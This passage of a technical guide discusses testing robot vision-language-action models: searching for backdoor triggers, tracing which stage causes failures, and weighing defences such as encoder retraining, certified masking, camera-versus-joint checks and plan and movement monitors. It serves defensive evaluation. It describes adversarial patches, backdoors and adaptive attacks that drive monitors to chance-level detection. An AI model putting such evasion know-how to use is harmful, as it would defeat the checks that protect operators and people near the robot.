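A trigger search quickly gets large. With 100 objects, 20 phrases and 10 starting postures, there are 20,000 combinations. Testing each one three times in simulation and flagging those that fail every time would catch most backdoors that nearly always work. A robot that normally succeeds 95% of the time would fail all three trials by chance in only 1 of 8,000 combinations, so the tester would run 60,000 trials and expect two or three false alarms to recheck. The search could still miss a trigger like FlowHijack's upside-down cup, because it doesn't vary how objects are oriented.

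The tester doesn't always have to guess the exact trigger. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, an orange mug also cut OFT's success rate to between 65% and 83%.

A tester with access to the weights can shorten the list before running any trials by measuring how much each object changes the vision stage's features. *BadVLA* reports that the similarity between features with and without its trigger fell from 0.98 before the attack to 0.21 after it. That measurement used a known trigger, and a backdoor in the action stage might not change these features.

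If the search finds a trigger, the café should go back to a copy of the model saved before the suspect training, since further fine-tuning may leave the behaviour in place. If it finds nothing, the tester should list every object, phrase and posture tried, because the result is only weak evidence about any others.

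## Find out which stage causes a failure

A recording of the kitchen robot knocking over the mug doesn't show where the error began. Suppose a sticker shifts the image features so that the mug seems to be 2 cm too far left. The language-mapping stage connects "mug" with the wrong spot, and the action stage outputs a smooth movement towards it. The gripper hits the mug, and the next camera image shows it lying on its side, a scene that may not have been in the training data. Most people who watched the recording would blame the action stage, even though it worked correctly.

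### How an error grows from one image to the next

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that VLA models learn from fixed sets of recordings, which seldom include recovery from a mistake. One wrong movement can put the robot in a situation its training didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. According to the theory the paper cites, the total error can then grow with the square of the task's length. A model that learns by acting in a live environment can partly correct itself, and its error grows only in proportion to the length.

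Suppose a task takes 100 movements and the robot has a 1% chance of a mistake at each. If it always recovers at once, it makes one wrong movement per task on average. If it never recovers, every movement after the first mistake is wrong too, and the average is about 37. In a task of 200 movements, the averages are 2 with recovery and about 114 without.

When an error occurs also matters. An error of 1 cm may do no harm while the gripper crosses the counter but ruin the task as it closes on the handle. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) tested models with instructions in several languages and found that a few steps at which the words strongly influence the movement cause a disproportionate share of the failures. A tester should therefore note the step at which an attacked trial first departs from the clean one.

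Some researchers sort failures by watching them. *In-Context VLA* (2026) assigns each failed trial by hand to the earliest responsible stage: perception, grounding or control. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but each label is a judgement until someone tests it by changing the suspected stage and repeating the trial. *VLAN* (2026), a study of navigation, warns that a correct identification followed by a failed action doesn't prove that the action stage is at fault, because the model may name an obstacle correctly but get its location wrong.

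### Change one thing and repeat the trial

A better test repeats each trial with the same weights, task, starting positions and random numbers, but disturbs only one stage. The tester then compares each disturbed trial with the undisturbed original. Pairing the trials removes much of the variation between easy and hard starting positions, so the test needs fewer trials to detect a given difference.

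The tester can hold everything else fixed for only one cycle, because the first altered movement changes the next image. It therefore helps to run the test both as a replay and as full trials. In the replay, the model processes recorded images and the arm doesn't move, which measures the direct effect of the disturbance. Full trials also include the effect of each movement on later images. If the disturbance shifts the commanded movement by 1 mm in the replay but the robot fails most full trials, small errors are probably building up.

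An altered image tests all three stages at once. To find where the error grows, the tester can measure the change at each join and compare it with the change that random noise of the same size causes. These are invented results:

| Where the tester measures | Change with random noise | Change with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 10% | 12% |
| Language model's output | 8% | 45% |
| Gripper movement | 2 mm | 30 mm |

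The attack changes the image features barely more than the noise does, but it changes the language model's output more than five times as much. The attacker has evidently found a change in the features that the language model is very sensitive to. Developers might retrain the encoder to suppress that change or retrain the language model to be less sensitive to it, so the measurement doesn't show which stage to repair.

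With access to the model's internals, the tester can also use activation patching, which means copying some of the numbers from the clean run into the attacked one. If copying only the features for the mug's squares brings the movement back to normal, damage to those features caused the error. Copying everything that passes from one stage to the next would prove little, because when the stages run in strict sequence, replacing all the numbers at any point after the attack always produces the clean movement.

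*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied this technique to the action stages of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. GR00T's sensitivity to the instruction was mainly in the early layers that connect movement to the image and words, while π0.5's was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The location of a weak point in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict where another model is weak.

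### Three models, disturbed stage by stage

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, used single-stage disturbances to ask whether reasoning makes a robot more robust. They compared three models:

- OFT, with about 7 billion parameters, doesn't reason before it acts.
- DeepThinkVLA, with about 3 billion, writes out its reasoning.
- RD-VLA, with 0.5 billion, passes its internal numbers through the same layers 12 times before it outputs a movement. This is latent reasoning, which produces no text for anyone to read.

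The team tested each condition in 600 trials, running each of LIBERO's 40 tasks five times with each of three random seeds. They added random noise to the image, altered the image with FGSM or ten steps of PGD, or added random noise to the finished movement commands, but not to the gripper's opening. The table shows success rates.

| Disturbance | OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
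| Image noise, 0.2 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transfer attack) |
| PGD, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Action noise, 0.1 | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Action noise, 0.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

Image noise of 0.2 is strong, typically changing a pixel's value by a fifth of the full range. It lowers RD-VLA's success rate by 74 percentage points. The gap between OFT and DeepThinkVLA under the same noise could be due to chance.

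Testing with FGSM alone would rank OFT above DeepThinkVLA, but PGD reverses the order. RD-VLA's FGSM figure isn't comparable with the other two because the team reused images it had made on DeepThinkVLA.

All three models fail almost completely when action noise rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the action scale from −1 to 1 covers 2 cm in either direction, as in the OpenVLA example, the typical error per movement rises from 2 mm to 1 cm. The team tested no levels in between, so the noise level at which each model starts to fail is unknown.

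This noise enters after the action stage has finished, so the test measures how much error the task and the later cycles can tolerate, not how well the action stage handles bad input. The test can't rule out the action stage as the cause of RD-VLA's collapse under image noise, although Trinh and colleagues use it for that purpose.

They also calculated that RD-VLA's last layer shrinks any change in its input to at most 9% of its size. This is better evidence, but the percentage depends on the scale of the model's internal numbers. Such calculations can also be far from what happens in use. For OFT's action stage, the calculated upper limit on growth was about 856 times, but the whole model's movement changed by only about half as much as the image noise.

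Only DeepThinkVLA has written reasoning to disturb. Swapping object names in it, as in the team's earlier study, lowered the success rate to 87.0%.

### What an amplification of 49 means

Trinh and colleagues measure how strongly a model magnifies a disturbance:

`amplification = average change in the movement / size of the change in the image`

The change in movement is measured as a single distance across all the action values. For RD-VLA under PGD, the amplification was about 49 at a budget of 8/255 (0.031). Multiplying the two gives an average change of about 1.5 in the model's action units. If seven values all changed equally, each would move by about 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1.

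A natural explanation is that each pass through the repeated layers magnifies the error a little. Under random image noise, RD-VLA's amplification was 8.22 times OFT's. If the 12 loops caused all of that difference, each would multiply the error by 1.192, because 1.192 to the power of 12 is about 8.22. Running 12 loops instead of 8 should then double the error:

`1.192^(12 − 8) ≈ 2.0`

The team ran RD-VLA with different numbers of loops, without retraining it, and attacked it each time.

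| Loops | Success without attack | Success under PGD | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 49.0 |

Amplification with 12 loops was 1.005 times that with 8. The comparison with 4 loops is less useful because the model was trained with about 12 and performs worse with 4 even without an attack. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the encoder and in the state the loops settle on, rather than in a build-up from loop to loop.

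The attack may have been too strong to test whether each extra loop magnifies errors. RD-VLA's average movement change was 1.510 at a budget of 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255, so doubling the budget added less than 2%. The movement had apparently changed about as much as it could, so extra loops couldn't have increased the change much even if each did magnify smaller errors. Answering the question would require repeating the test at a budget low enough that the movement change still grows with the budget. The result does show that cutting the loops from 12 to 8 wouldn't protect RD-VLA from this attack.

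The model's amplification of 49 depends on the attack budget. At 4/255, it is about 96, because nearly the same change in movement is divided by half the budget. DeepThinkVLA's amplification under FGSM fell from 67 at 2/255 to 8 at 32/255, while its success rate fell from 86.2% to 25.8%. Because a higher amplification can go with less damage, an assessor should compare these figures only at the same budget and under the same kind of attack.

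### Does the reasoning design explain the difference?

The study has only one model for each design, so Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that any statement about a design is really a statement about one model. Besides their reasoning, the three models differ in their vision-language backbones, action stages and training. OFT and RD-VLA use backbones from the same family, but OFT is 14 times as large. DeepThinkVLA uses a different backbone.

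They argue that size can't be the explanation, because DeepThinkVLA is the middle model in size but resisted best. Three models are too few to rule size out. RD-VLA is by far the weakest and also the smallest, by a factor of six, so a small model might be fragile whatever its design.

A change within a single model is more informative. The team ran DeepThinkVLA with its reasoning left blank, which keeps the backbone, size and action stage the same. Across 700 matched pairs of trials under image noise, both versions had the same outcome in 648. In 31 pairs only the version with reasoning succeeded, and in 21 only the version without it did. An imbalance this large would arise by chance about one time in five, and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of reasoning runs from −0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepThinkVLA's tolerance of noise therefore seems to come from something other than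 its written reasoning, although the team credits the reasoning with correcting errors in an appendix to the paper. Blank reasoning also differs from the model's training data, which could affect the comparison.

There is no equivalent test for RD-VLA. It would require two models with the same size, backbone and training data, one with the repeated layers and one without.

The team also ran the three models on the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, which uses ordinary changes instead of attacks. RD-VLA's success rate dropped by over 40 percentage points more than OFT's when the camera angle, lighting, background, image noise or instruction changed. All three models did badly when the robot's starting position changed. OFT's success rate fell from 95.0% to 37.5% and RD-VLA's from 92.5% to 25.4%.

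RD-VLA's success rate also fell when the instructions were changed, to 25.4%, compared with 85.0% for OFT. This complicates the team's explanation, because the words don't pass through the image encoder, so the encoder alone can't account for the failure. The repeated layers might explain it, and so might a small model's limited ability to handle anything new.

These confounds don't affect the findings about the copies tested. The RD-VLA copy fails under image disturbances that the other two largely withstand, and the gap under random noise is far too large to be due to chance. OFT is much weaker against PGD than its FGSM result suggests. The study doesn't establish that latent reasoning makes robots fragile in general. Since every trial ran in simulation, it also doesn't show how often any of the three would fail on a real arm.

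### Which channel is the most fragile?

Guo and colleagues tested 17 disturbances in four channels (actions, images, instructions and surroundings) and concluded that actions are the most fragile. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 disturbances on seven models and reached nearly the opposite result. They paired every disturbed trial with an undisturbed one that used the same task and seed.

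The table shows what fraction of its normal success rate the robot kept, averaged over the disturbances in each channel. The π0 column is calculated from the published results for each disturbance.

| Channel | π0, Guo and colleagues | Seven models, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 46% | 60.8% |
| Images | 65% | 55.4% |
| Instructions | 84% | 56.4% |
| Joint and gripper readings | Not tested | 54.0% |
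| Surroundings | 78% | 73.8% |

The averages depend on which disturbances each team chose and how strong it made them. Guo and colleagues added random action noise with a typical size of 0.3, while Chen and colleagues used at most 0.1. Chen and colleagues also covered up to 40% of the image, which was the most damaging of their 22 disturbances. Even in the study that ranks actions as most fragile, each model's worst result came from an altered image. π0 had a success rate of 20.8% when a tenth of the pixels were stuck at an extreme value, compared with 23.0% when every action value had a constant offset. OpenVLA completed 0.8% of trials under strong pixel noise.

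A single type of disturbance can also lower the score for a whole channel. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OFT kept about 65% of its success under three kinds of changed instruction, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained irrelevant extra clauses.

Their figures may include a loss that the disturbance didn't cause. One model kept about 68% of its success at every strength of motion blur, from mild to severe. Running the disturbance software with its strength set to zero would show whether something else differs between the clean and disturbed trials.

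### Noise in pixels and noise in actions

Guo and colleagues tried to put the channels on one scale by expressing each disturbance as a percentage of the largest value allowed in its channel. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% with 2.5% action noise and to zero with 5%. The model withstood larger percentage disturbances to its inputs.

The percentages aren't equivalent, however. Independent noise of 5% in each pixel partly cancels out, so it shifts the average brightness of a 196-pixel image patch by only about 0.4%. A movement command has just a few values, and an error in one goes straight to the arm.

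The percentage by which an input changes doesn't predict the damage, even within one channel. In the study of the three models, OFT's success rate was 89.0% under random noise with a typical size of 20% of the pixel range, but 18.2% under PGD, which changed each pixel by at most 3.1% of that range.

For actions, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. When Guo and colleagues added a random error of up to 0.04 to each action value, π0 completed 63.5% of trials. With a constant offset of 0.03, it completed only 23.0%. On the scale of the OpenVLA example, the constant offset moves the gripper 0.6 mm off course with each movement, which adds up to 15 mm along one axis after 25 movements. The random errors can reach 0.8 mm per movement, but they go in both directions and partly cancel, so they typically total only about 2 mm after 25 movements.

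Results for action noise alone also conflict. At a noise level of 0.1 (5% of a range from −1 to 1), π0 failed completely, but all three models in the study by Trinh and colleagues still completed at least 76% of trials. The models differ, and the noise probably does too. In a separate test with Gaussian noise, the kind Trinh and colleagues used, π0 completed 31.4% of trials at 0.3, which fits between their results at 0.1 and 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with complete failure at 0.1 unless the two tests of π0 used different kinds of noise or different scales. An assessor who relies on either figure should check the published code.

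Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility of actions to errors building up in the loop. This explains why small action errors can do so much harm. But an altered image also causes wrong movements that build up in the same way, so it doesn't explain why action errors should do more harm than errors that begin elsewhere.

### Choose budgets that answer a question

For the café, the most useful limit on each attack is what someone there could do. A customer can put a sticker of a certain size in the robot's view, and a person on the Wi-Fi can change the movement commands as far as the controller allows. The operator can compare the robot's success rate under these two attacks to decide which access to restrict first, but a developer can't use that comparison to determine which stage is weaker.

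For the developer, the tester can replay recorded images and adjust the image disturbance and the action noise until each changes the gripper's movement by the same average amount, say 2 mm. If the robot then fails 60% of full trials with the altered images but only 10% with the action noise, the average size of the immediate error can't explain the difference. The image errors may all push the gripper in the same direction, or they may be largest during the grasp. The tester can tell which from the recorded movements.

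Joint readings need the same treatment, because the café's π0 uses them. Chen and colleagues added random errors of 1 to 5 cm and 5 to 15 degrees to the reported gripper position, and the seven models kept an average of 39% of their normal success rate. When the readings were always missing, OFT kept 7%, while π0.5 did about as well as when they were occasionally missing. These were random faults, not attacks, but the results help fill the gap in published evidence about false readings.

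## Choose protections and test whether they hold

The café's operator can't cover every row of the map with one protection. Protections act at different points on the data path, and each depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to break.

| Where it acts | What it does | What it assumes | What it costs | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Retraining makes patched images produce nearly normal features | Later attacks resemble the ones used in training | Training time, and sometimes success without an attack | False instructions, misleading signs, faults in later stages |
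| Camera image | Software covers parts of the image and checks that the movement stays similar | The altered area fits inside one square of known size | Many predictions for each decision | Larger patterns, or several at once |
| Between stages | Software compares two sources of the same fact | The attacker can't corrupt both | Calibration and false alarms | Errors that both sources share |
| Movement commands | A monitor flags unusual movements | Harmful movements look unusual | False alarms | A normal movement to the wrong place |
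| Outside the model | A controller limits space, speed, force and the age of messages | Someone set the limits correctly and the attacker can't change them | Interrupted work | Mistakes within the limits |

### Harden the vision encoder

Retraining the encoder doesn't slow the robot down, because only the weights change. Xu, Koh and colleagues, who designed EDPA, also retrained OpenVLA's encoder to withstand it. They reduced two errors together:

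`loss = 0.5 × |new(clean) − old(clean)|² + 0.5 × |new(patched) − old(clean)|²`

`old` and `new` are the encoder's features before and after retraining. Minimising the first error preserves the features of ordinary images, and minimising the second teaches the encoder to produce the same features when a patch is in view. The team trained on patches from every stage of their optimisation and restarted from a random pattern every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder wouldn't adapt to a single pattern.

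OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 65.8%. It was 39.4% on the Spatial tasks but still 91.2% on the Long tasks. Without an attack, the average failure rate rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, but it rose by 5.3 points on the Object tasks and fell by 4.1 on the Goal tasks.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) retrains the encoder with a different aim. The method, SARF, uses the original model on clean images as a reference. It trains the encoder to keep three things stable when a patch is present: which parts of the image the tokens that produce the movement attend to, the image features, and the relationships between the squares that matter for the instruction. The researchers tested SARF against their own patch, AGSD, which draws the movement tokens' attention to itself and disturbs the image features.

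The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rates in LIBERO.

| Image | No defence | EDPA's retraining | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random patch | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100.0% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

SARF's result against AGSD comes from an adaptive attack, in which the team optimised a new patch against the retrained model. But they kept the same objective, which targets the attention that SARF stabilises. An attacker who knew about SARF might instead optimise a patch against the retrained model to target the robot's movements, as UADA does. The paper doesn't describe that test and leaves adaptive attacks by outsiders to future work.

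An assessor should also be careful with the middle column. In the first four rows, the failure rates for all four task groups match those published by Xu, Koh and colleagues to the decimal, although the reported spreads differ. Zhang and colleagues may have copied the earlier results instead of repeating the tests. If so, differences in patch placement could explain part of SARF's advantage.

The part of SARF that corrects attention provides most of the protection. Removing that part raised the failure rate under AGSD on the Spatial tasks from 17.0% to 87.5%. Without the part that keeps features near their original values, the robot failed 31.6% of trials with no attack, compared with 14.4% under the full method.

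On a real PiPER arm, Zhang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 72% with no patch, 23% with a printed AGSD patch, and 65% with the same patch and a model protected by SARF. They used the same print for both models, so this wasn't an adaptive test. They also don't report SARF's success rate on the real arm without a patch, so we don't know whether it lowers performance in normal use.

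The researchers applied SARF only to OpenVLA. To use it on a flow-matching model such as the café's π0, developers would first have to find which attention links determine the robot's movement.

Retraining can also protect against interference with the camera itself. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues used adversarial training to make VLA models more robust to their sensor attacks, and report that the models kept their normal performance. The café would still need to test this defense with its own cameras.

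### Cover parts of the image and compare the movements

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has tried yet. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from image classification to robot movements. They assume that all the altered pixels in each camera's image fit inside one square of a known maximum size. The square can be anywhere in the image and contain any pattern.

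The software has a grid of masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. If the masks are `M` pixels wide and a new one starts every `s` pixels, at least one of them fully covers any patch up to this width:

`largest patch = M − s + 1`

Masks 75 pixels wide that start every 38 pixels can therefore cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide. Nobody knows which mask covers the patch, so the software tries them in pairs:

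1. It covers the image with one mask, and the model predicts a movement.
2. It keeps that mask in place, adds every mask in the grid in turn, and has the model predict again each time.
3. If none of the added masks changes the movement much, the robot carries out the movement from step 1. Otherwise the software starts again with a different first mask.

One of the added masks must have hidden the patch completely, so a movement that passes is close to one the model would have predicted with the patch hidden.

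To decide how much change to allow, Lu, Peng and colleagues measured how far the movements differed in clean trials, which had no attack. They then chose `α`, the share of clean trials that may exceed the limit. Their main results use an `α` of 0.5, so up to half of all clean trials can go without a certificate. With 99 calibration trials, the limit would be the 50th lowest score. A smaller `α` would reject fewer clean trials but permit larger differences, so the certificate would guarantee less.

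In these tests, a robot without a certificate carried out the best movement available instead of stopping. The paper reports all successes and certified successes separately. In simulation, π0 completed an average of 83.5% of trials under patch attacks, but only 61.8% with a certificate throughout. OFT's figure was 94% on both measures. The results table doesn't include success rates under the same attacks without the defence, so it can't show how much CertVLA helped.

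On a real arm, π0.5 completed 9 of 10 trials with no patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with a patch and CertVLA, 3 of them certified. The improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

The certificate covers the robot's movement but doesn't by itself guarantee that the robot completes the task. If a mask hides the mug, all the predictions might agree on a movement that misses it. The paper guarantees success only if the masked predictions are also good enough to complete the task.

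Certification also takes time. With the 64 masks used in some tests, even a decision that passes with the first mask needs 66 predictions: one with no mask, one with the first mask, and 64 with a second mask added. π0 takes about 0.07 seconds per prediction, so running them one after another would take nearly five seconds. The faster arms need a new action chunk every half second. Running predictions in parallel would shorten the delay, but an operator needs a measurement of how long it actually is.

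The size limit also needs checking. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 38-pixel patch covers less than 3% of the picture, while Xu, Koh and colleagues used 50-pixel patches, which cover 5%. In the café, a sticker on the mug could appear larger than the limit as the wrist camera approaches, and two stickers at opposite ends of the counter would violate the assumption of a single small patch from the start.

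### Compare the camera with the joints

Many patches disturb the features that encode the position of the robot's arm, as the vision-stage tests showed. Wang, Xu and Li built a defence on this in November 2026. A patch can change the arm's apparent position in the encoder's features, but it can't change the angles the joint sensors measure.

**The software predicts where the arm should appear in the image.** It uses a 3D model of the wrist, palm and gripper, along with the joint readings, to calculate where these parts are in the room. It then uses the camera's known position and lens to calculate which squares of the image should show them.

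**Find where the encoder places it.** As in their analysis of phantom robots, the authors compare each square with the typical features of the arm and the background, learned here from 1,000 clean images per group of tasks. Each square gets a score:

`robot-likeness = distance from background features − distance from robot features`

A formula like the one for attention then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

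**Measure the disagreement.** The software combines each square's share with its distance from the nearest square where the arm should be:

`disagreement = √( Σ share_k × distance_k² )`

Suppose 75% of the total is where the arm should be and 25% is on a sticker eight squares away. The disagreement is √(0.25 × 8²), or 4 squares. If only 1% were misplaced, by two squares, the disagreement would be √(0.01 × 2²), or 0.2 squares.

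The authors added random-noise patches to clean images and set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of these images exceeded it. They used no adversarial patches for this, so the threshold isn't tuned to the attacks in the test.

**The software masks suspect squares.** After an alarm, it calculates which pixels contribute most to the disagreement, averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image. It ranks the squares, excluding those where the arm should be. It then masks the top-ranked squares one at a time, so the encoder can't use them, until the disagreement falls below the threshold or it reaches its masking limit. The robot continues with the remaining squares.

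The next table gives average success rates over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with 100 trials per group.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | π0, undefended | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| UADA | 0% | 64% | Not run | Not run |
| Second robotic arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

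The defence restored most of the success lost to attacks and did not measurably reduce performance in the clean trials. It flagged 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, and wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images, respectively.

Those false-alarm rates are per image, not per trial. If a task takes 100 images and the errors are independent, a rate of 1.7% produces at least one false alarm in 82% of trials. Neighbouring images are similar, so the real share is probably lower. Here a false alarm only masks a few squares, which fits the unchanged clean success rate. If the café stopped the robot at every alarm, the same detector could make the robot nearly useless.

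The paper also compared its detector with five that use only the image. Each was scored by AUROC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. On π0, one of the image-only detectors did at least as well as the new one against patches. The joint readings made the clearest difference with the second robotic arm, where the new detector scored 0.95 on π0 and the image-only detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.71. A second arm looks natural, so the image alone shows little sign of an attack.

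### The trial on a real arm

Wang, Xu and Li also tried the defence on their real OpenVLA robot, a WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The UPA patch had cut its successes from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20, and the arm succeeded in 16 of 20 with the defence on. That improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the defended success rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

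The detector raised an alarm in all 20 defended trials. This result is hard to interpret because the paper reports no real-arm trials with the defence on and no patch in view. A detector that always raised an alarm would get the same result.

The paper calls the defence lightweight but doesn't report how much delay it adds. After an alarm, the defence processes 16 noisy copies of the image, then runs the encoder again for each square it masks. The robot may have to do this for every image while a patch stays in view.

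### An attacker who knows about the defence

The authors made two adaptive attacks, both in simulation, using UADA patches against OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks. The first was the patch described earlier, which had to leave the real arm's features intact. For the second, they added the disagreement score to the patch's objective, so the optimiser had to cause errors and avoid an alarm at once. When avoiding the alarm had little weight, the patch still worked but the detector caught it. Giving it a lot of weight made the patch harder to detect, but the patch then did about as little damage as random noise.

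This is better evidence than exists for most defences, but it covers only one type of patch, one model and one group of tasks. π0, which the café uses, had the lower detection rate. No test included an attacker who tries to make the defence mask the mug.

The defence can miss attacks on objects, as its paper acknowledges. A textured mug can mislead the model about the mug while the arm's features remain normal, so the camera's view of the arm still matches the joint readings. The paper predicts that such attacks will transfer poorly because the attacker needs to know the task and the object. But anyone in a café can see that the robot handles mugs, and some of Tex3D's textures transferred from OpenVLA to π0.

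The detector may also miss a patch on the gripper, as in DRIFT. Such a patch lies where the arm should appear, so it would add little to the disagreement, and the software never masks those squares. In tests with patches at 50 positions, the detector still worked when a patch was close to the arm, but the published distances start at one square away.

The defence also depends on accurate joint readings and a camera that hasn't moved. If someone falsifies the readings, the software will calculate the wrong position for the arm and could mask the real one. A camera knocked out of position causes a similar mismatch between where the arm is expected and where it appears in the image. The paper presents this as a useful way to detect a shifted camera, with an AUROC of about 0.95 for a turn of 5 degrees. Staff would still have to find out whether an alarm means an attack or a bumped camera.

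### Why two checks can fail together

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested monitors that use only the model's own outputs. One monitor checks DeepThinkVLA's written plan for consistency, mainly by comparing the object in the plan with the object in the instruction. Its AUROC was 0.996 when object names in the plan had been swapped, but 0.493, no better than chance, against an attacker who knew how the check worked. In full trials, the share of altered plans it flagged fell from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below its false-alarm rate of 6.3%.

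An attacker who alters the camera image can evade the check without knowing about it, because its AUROC for altered or noisy images was only between 0.46 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

Checking whether a robot's movement agrees with its plan can miss an altered image, because the plan and the movement both come from the same image features. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the mug, and a patch makes the bowl look like the mug. The plan matches the instruction, but the arm moves smoothly to the bowl. The movement still appears to agree with the plan, even though the arm has gone to the wrong object. In the tests with altered images, the average agreement score moved by at most 0.022 from its normal value of 0.867.

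Adding a second check helps only if the two checks miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If a corrupted image misleads both checks, 10% may still get past. The joint readings in the defence by Wang, Xu and Li don't pass through the camera, so the comparison that uses them can reveal errors that the plan check can't.

Trinh and colleagues also combined the plan check with a monitor that measures how unusual a movement is compared with clean trials of the same task. They attacked the camera images with PGD and set the alarm threshold to give false alarms in about 8% of clean trials.

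| Monitor | Clean trials flagged | Attacked trials flagged | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 49.8% |
| Plan check only | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% |
| Movement monitor only | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% |
| Both, with equal weight | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% |

No combination raised success above 49.8%, and none could have, because the team counted every flagged trial as a failure. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored highest. The result therefore shows only that stopping after an alarm can't complete more tasks, not that the monitors are useless.

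The combined monitor flagged and stopped 27.7% of all trials. This lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, so the stopped trials included 7.7% of all trials that would have succeeded and 20% that would have failed anyway. The monitor therefore caught about 40% of the failures and stopped about 15% of the successes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does compared with an interrupted task.

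An adaptive attack weakened this monitor too. When the attacker also optimised the images to keep the movements looking normal, the monitor's AUROC on the Object tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.67.

### Compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate

In an earlier comparison, success was 24.6 percentage points higher with the combined monitor than with the plan check. This apparent advantage arose because the plan check's threshold was so strict that it stopped 40% to 67% of clean trials, and every stopped trial counted as a failure. Trinh and colleagues found this problem themselves and left the figure out of their main results. When they set both monitors to the same target, the advantage disappeared.

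Even a correctly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the staff when attacks are rare. Suppose the café's robot does 1,000 tasks, someone attacks 10 of them, and the combined monitor performs as it did in the simulation:

- False alarms: 990 × 8.5% ≈ 84
- Attacks detected: 10 × 27.7% ≈ 3
- Attacks missed: about 7

Only about 3 of 87 alarms would be real. At 100 tasks a day, staff would handle eight or nine alarms daily, with a real one every three or four days. Staff would probably soon start to dismiss the alarms.

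Better detection alone wouldn't solve this. Even if the monitor caught all 10 attacks, it would still raise 84 false alarms, and about one alarm in nine would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.5% to about 0.3%.

### Enforce limits outside the model

The café needs checks on the messages that reach the robot, as well as the motion controller's limits on space, speed and force. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out that delayed or replayed camera images may look valid unless the system can verify when they were taken and where they came from. They recommend trusted timestamps, source authentication, freshness checks and action leases.

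An action lease gives the robot permission to move for a limited time. π0 needs about 0.09 seconds for a prediction over Wi-Fi, and a chunk of actions on the faster arms lasts 0.5 seconds. That adds up to about 0.59 seconds, so the controller could reject any movement based on an image more than 0.7 seconds old. If someone delayed the connection by a second, the arm would stop instead of reaching for a mug that may no longer be there.

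These checks need protected keys and synchronised clocks, and an unreliable connection will interrupt normal work. They also can't protect against a printed patch, because an uncompromised camera will sign and timestamp a picture of the patch like any other.

### What a credible defence report contains

Liu and colleagues ask for evidence that an attack is physically possible, that results transfer between robots and last over long tasks, and that the defence is fast enough. The supplier's report on a particular robot should also contain the following.

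To measure how much a defence reduces normal performance, the supplier should run the same tasks with the defence on and off, with no attack present, both in simulation and on the real arm. Detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 trials in each condition, so 20 trials on a real arm can rule out only a large drop.

Evaluators should compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate in clean trials and report whether that rate is per image or per trial. If a monitor raises no alarm in 20 clean trials, its true false-alarm rate per trial could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials without an alarm.

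Someone other than the developers should run an adaptive attack on the complete system, with full knowledge of the defence, including the alarm threshold and how the system responds to an alarm. They should try more than one objective and report the most damaging result. If the defence fails only when the attacker has the model's weights, the operator can judge the risk by considering who could obtain them.

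Protections need testing in full trials, because detecting attacks in recorded images doesn't show whether the robot finishes the task. The report should count completed tasks, safe stops and harmful failures separately.

Li and colleagues warn that a correct intervention can come too late to matter. The report should therefore give the delay between the camera image and the changed movement, measured on the customer's own computer, for the slowest cases as well as the average.

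The safe response to an alarm depends on what the arm is doing. If the gripper is empty, the arm can stop. If it is holding a full mug over the edge of the counter, the arm may need to move back and set the mug down, using a stored path that doesn't depend on the suspect camera. The tester should trigger alarms in both situations, repeat the tests with a soft dummy hand in the arm's way, and record where the arm and the mug end up.
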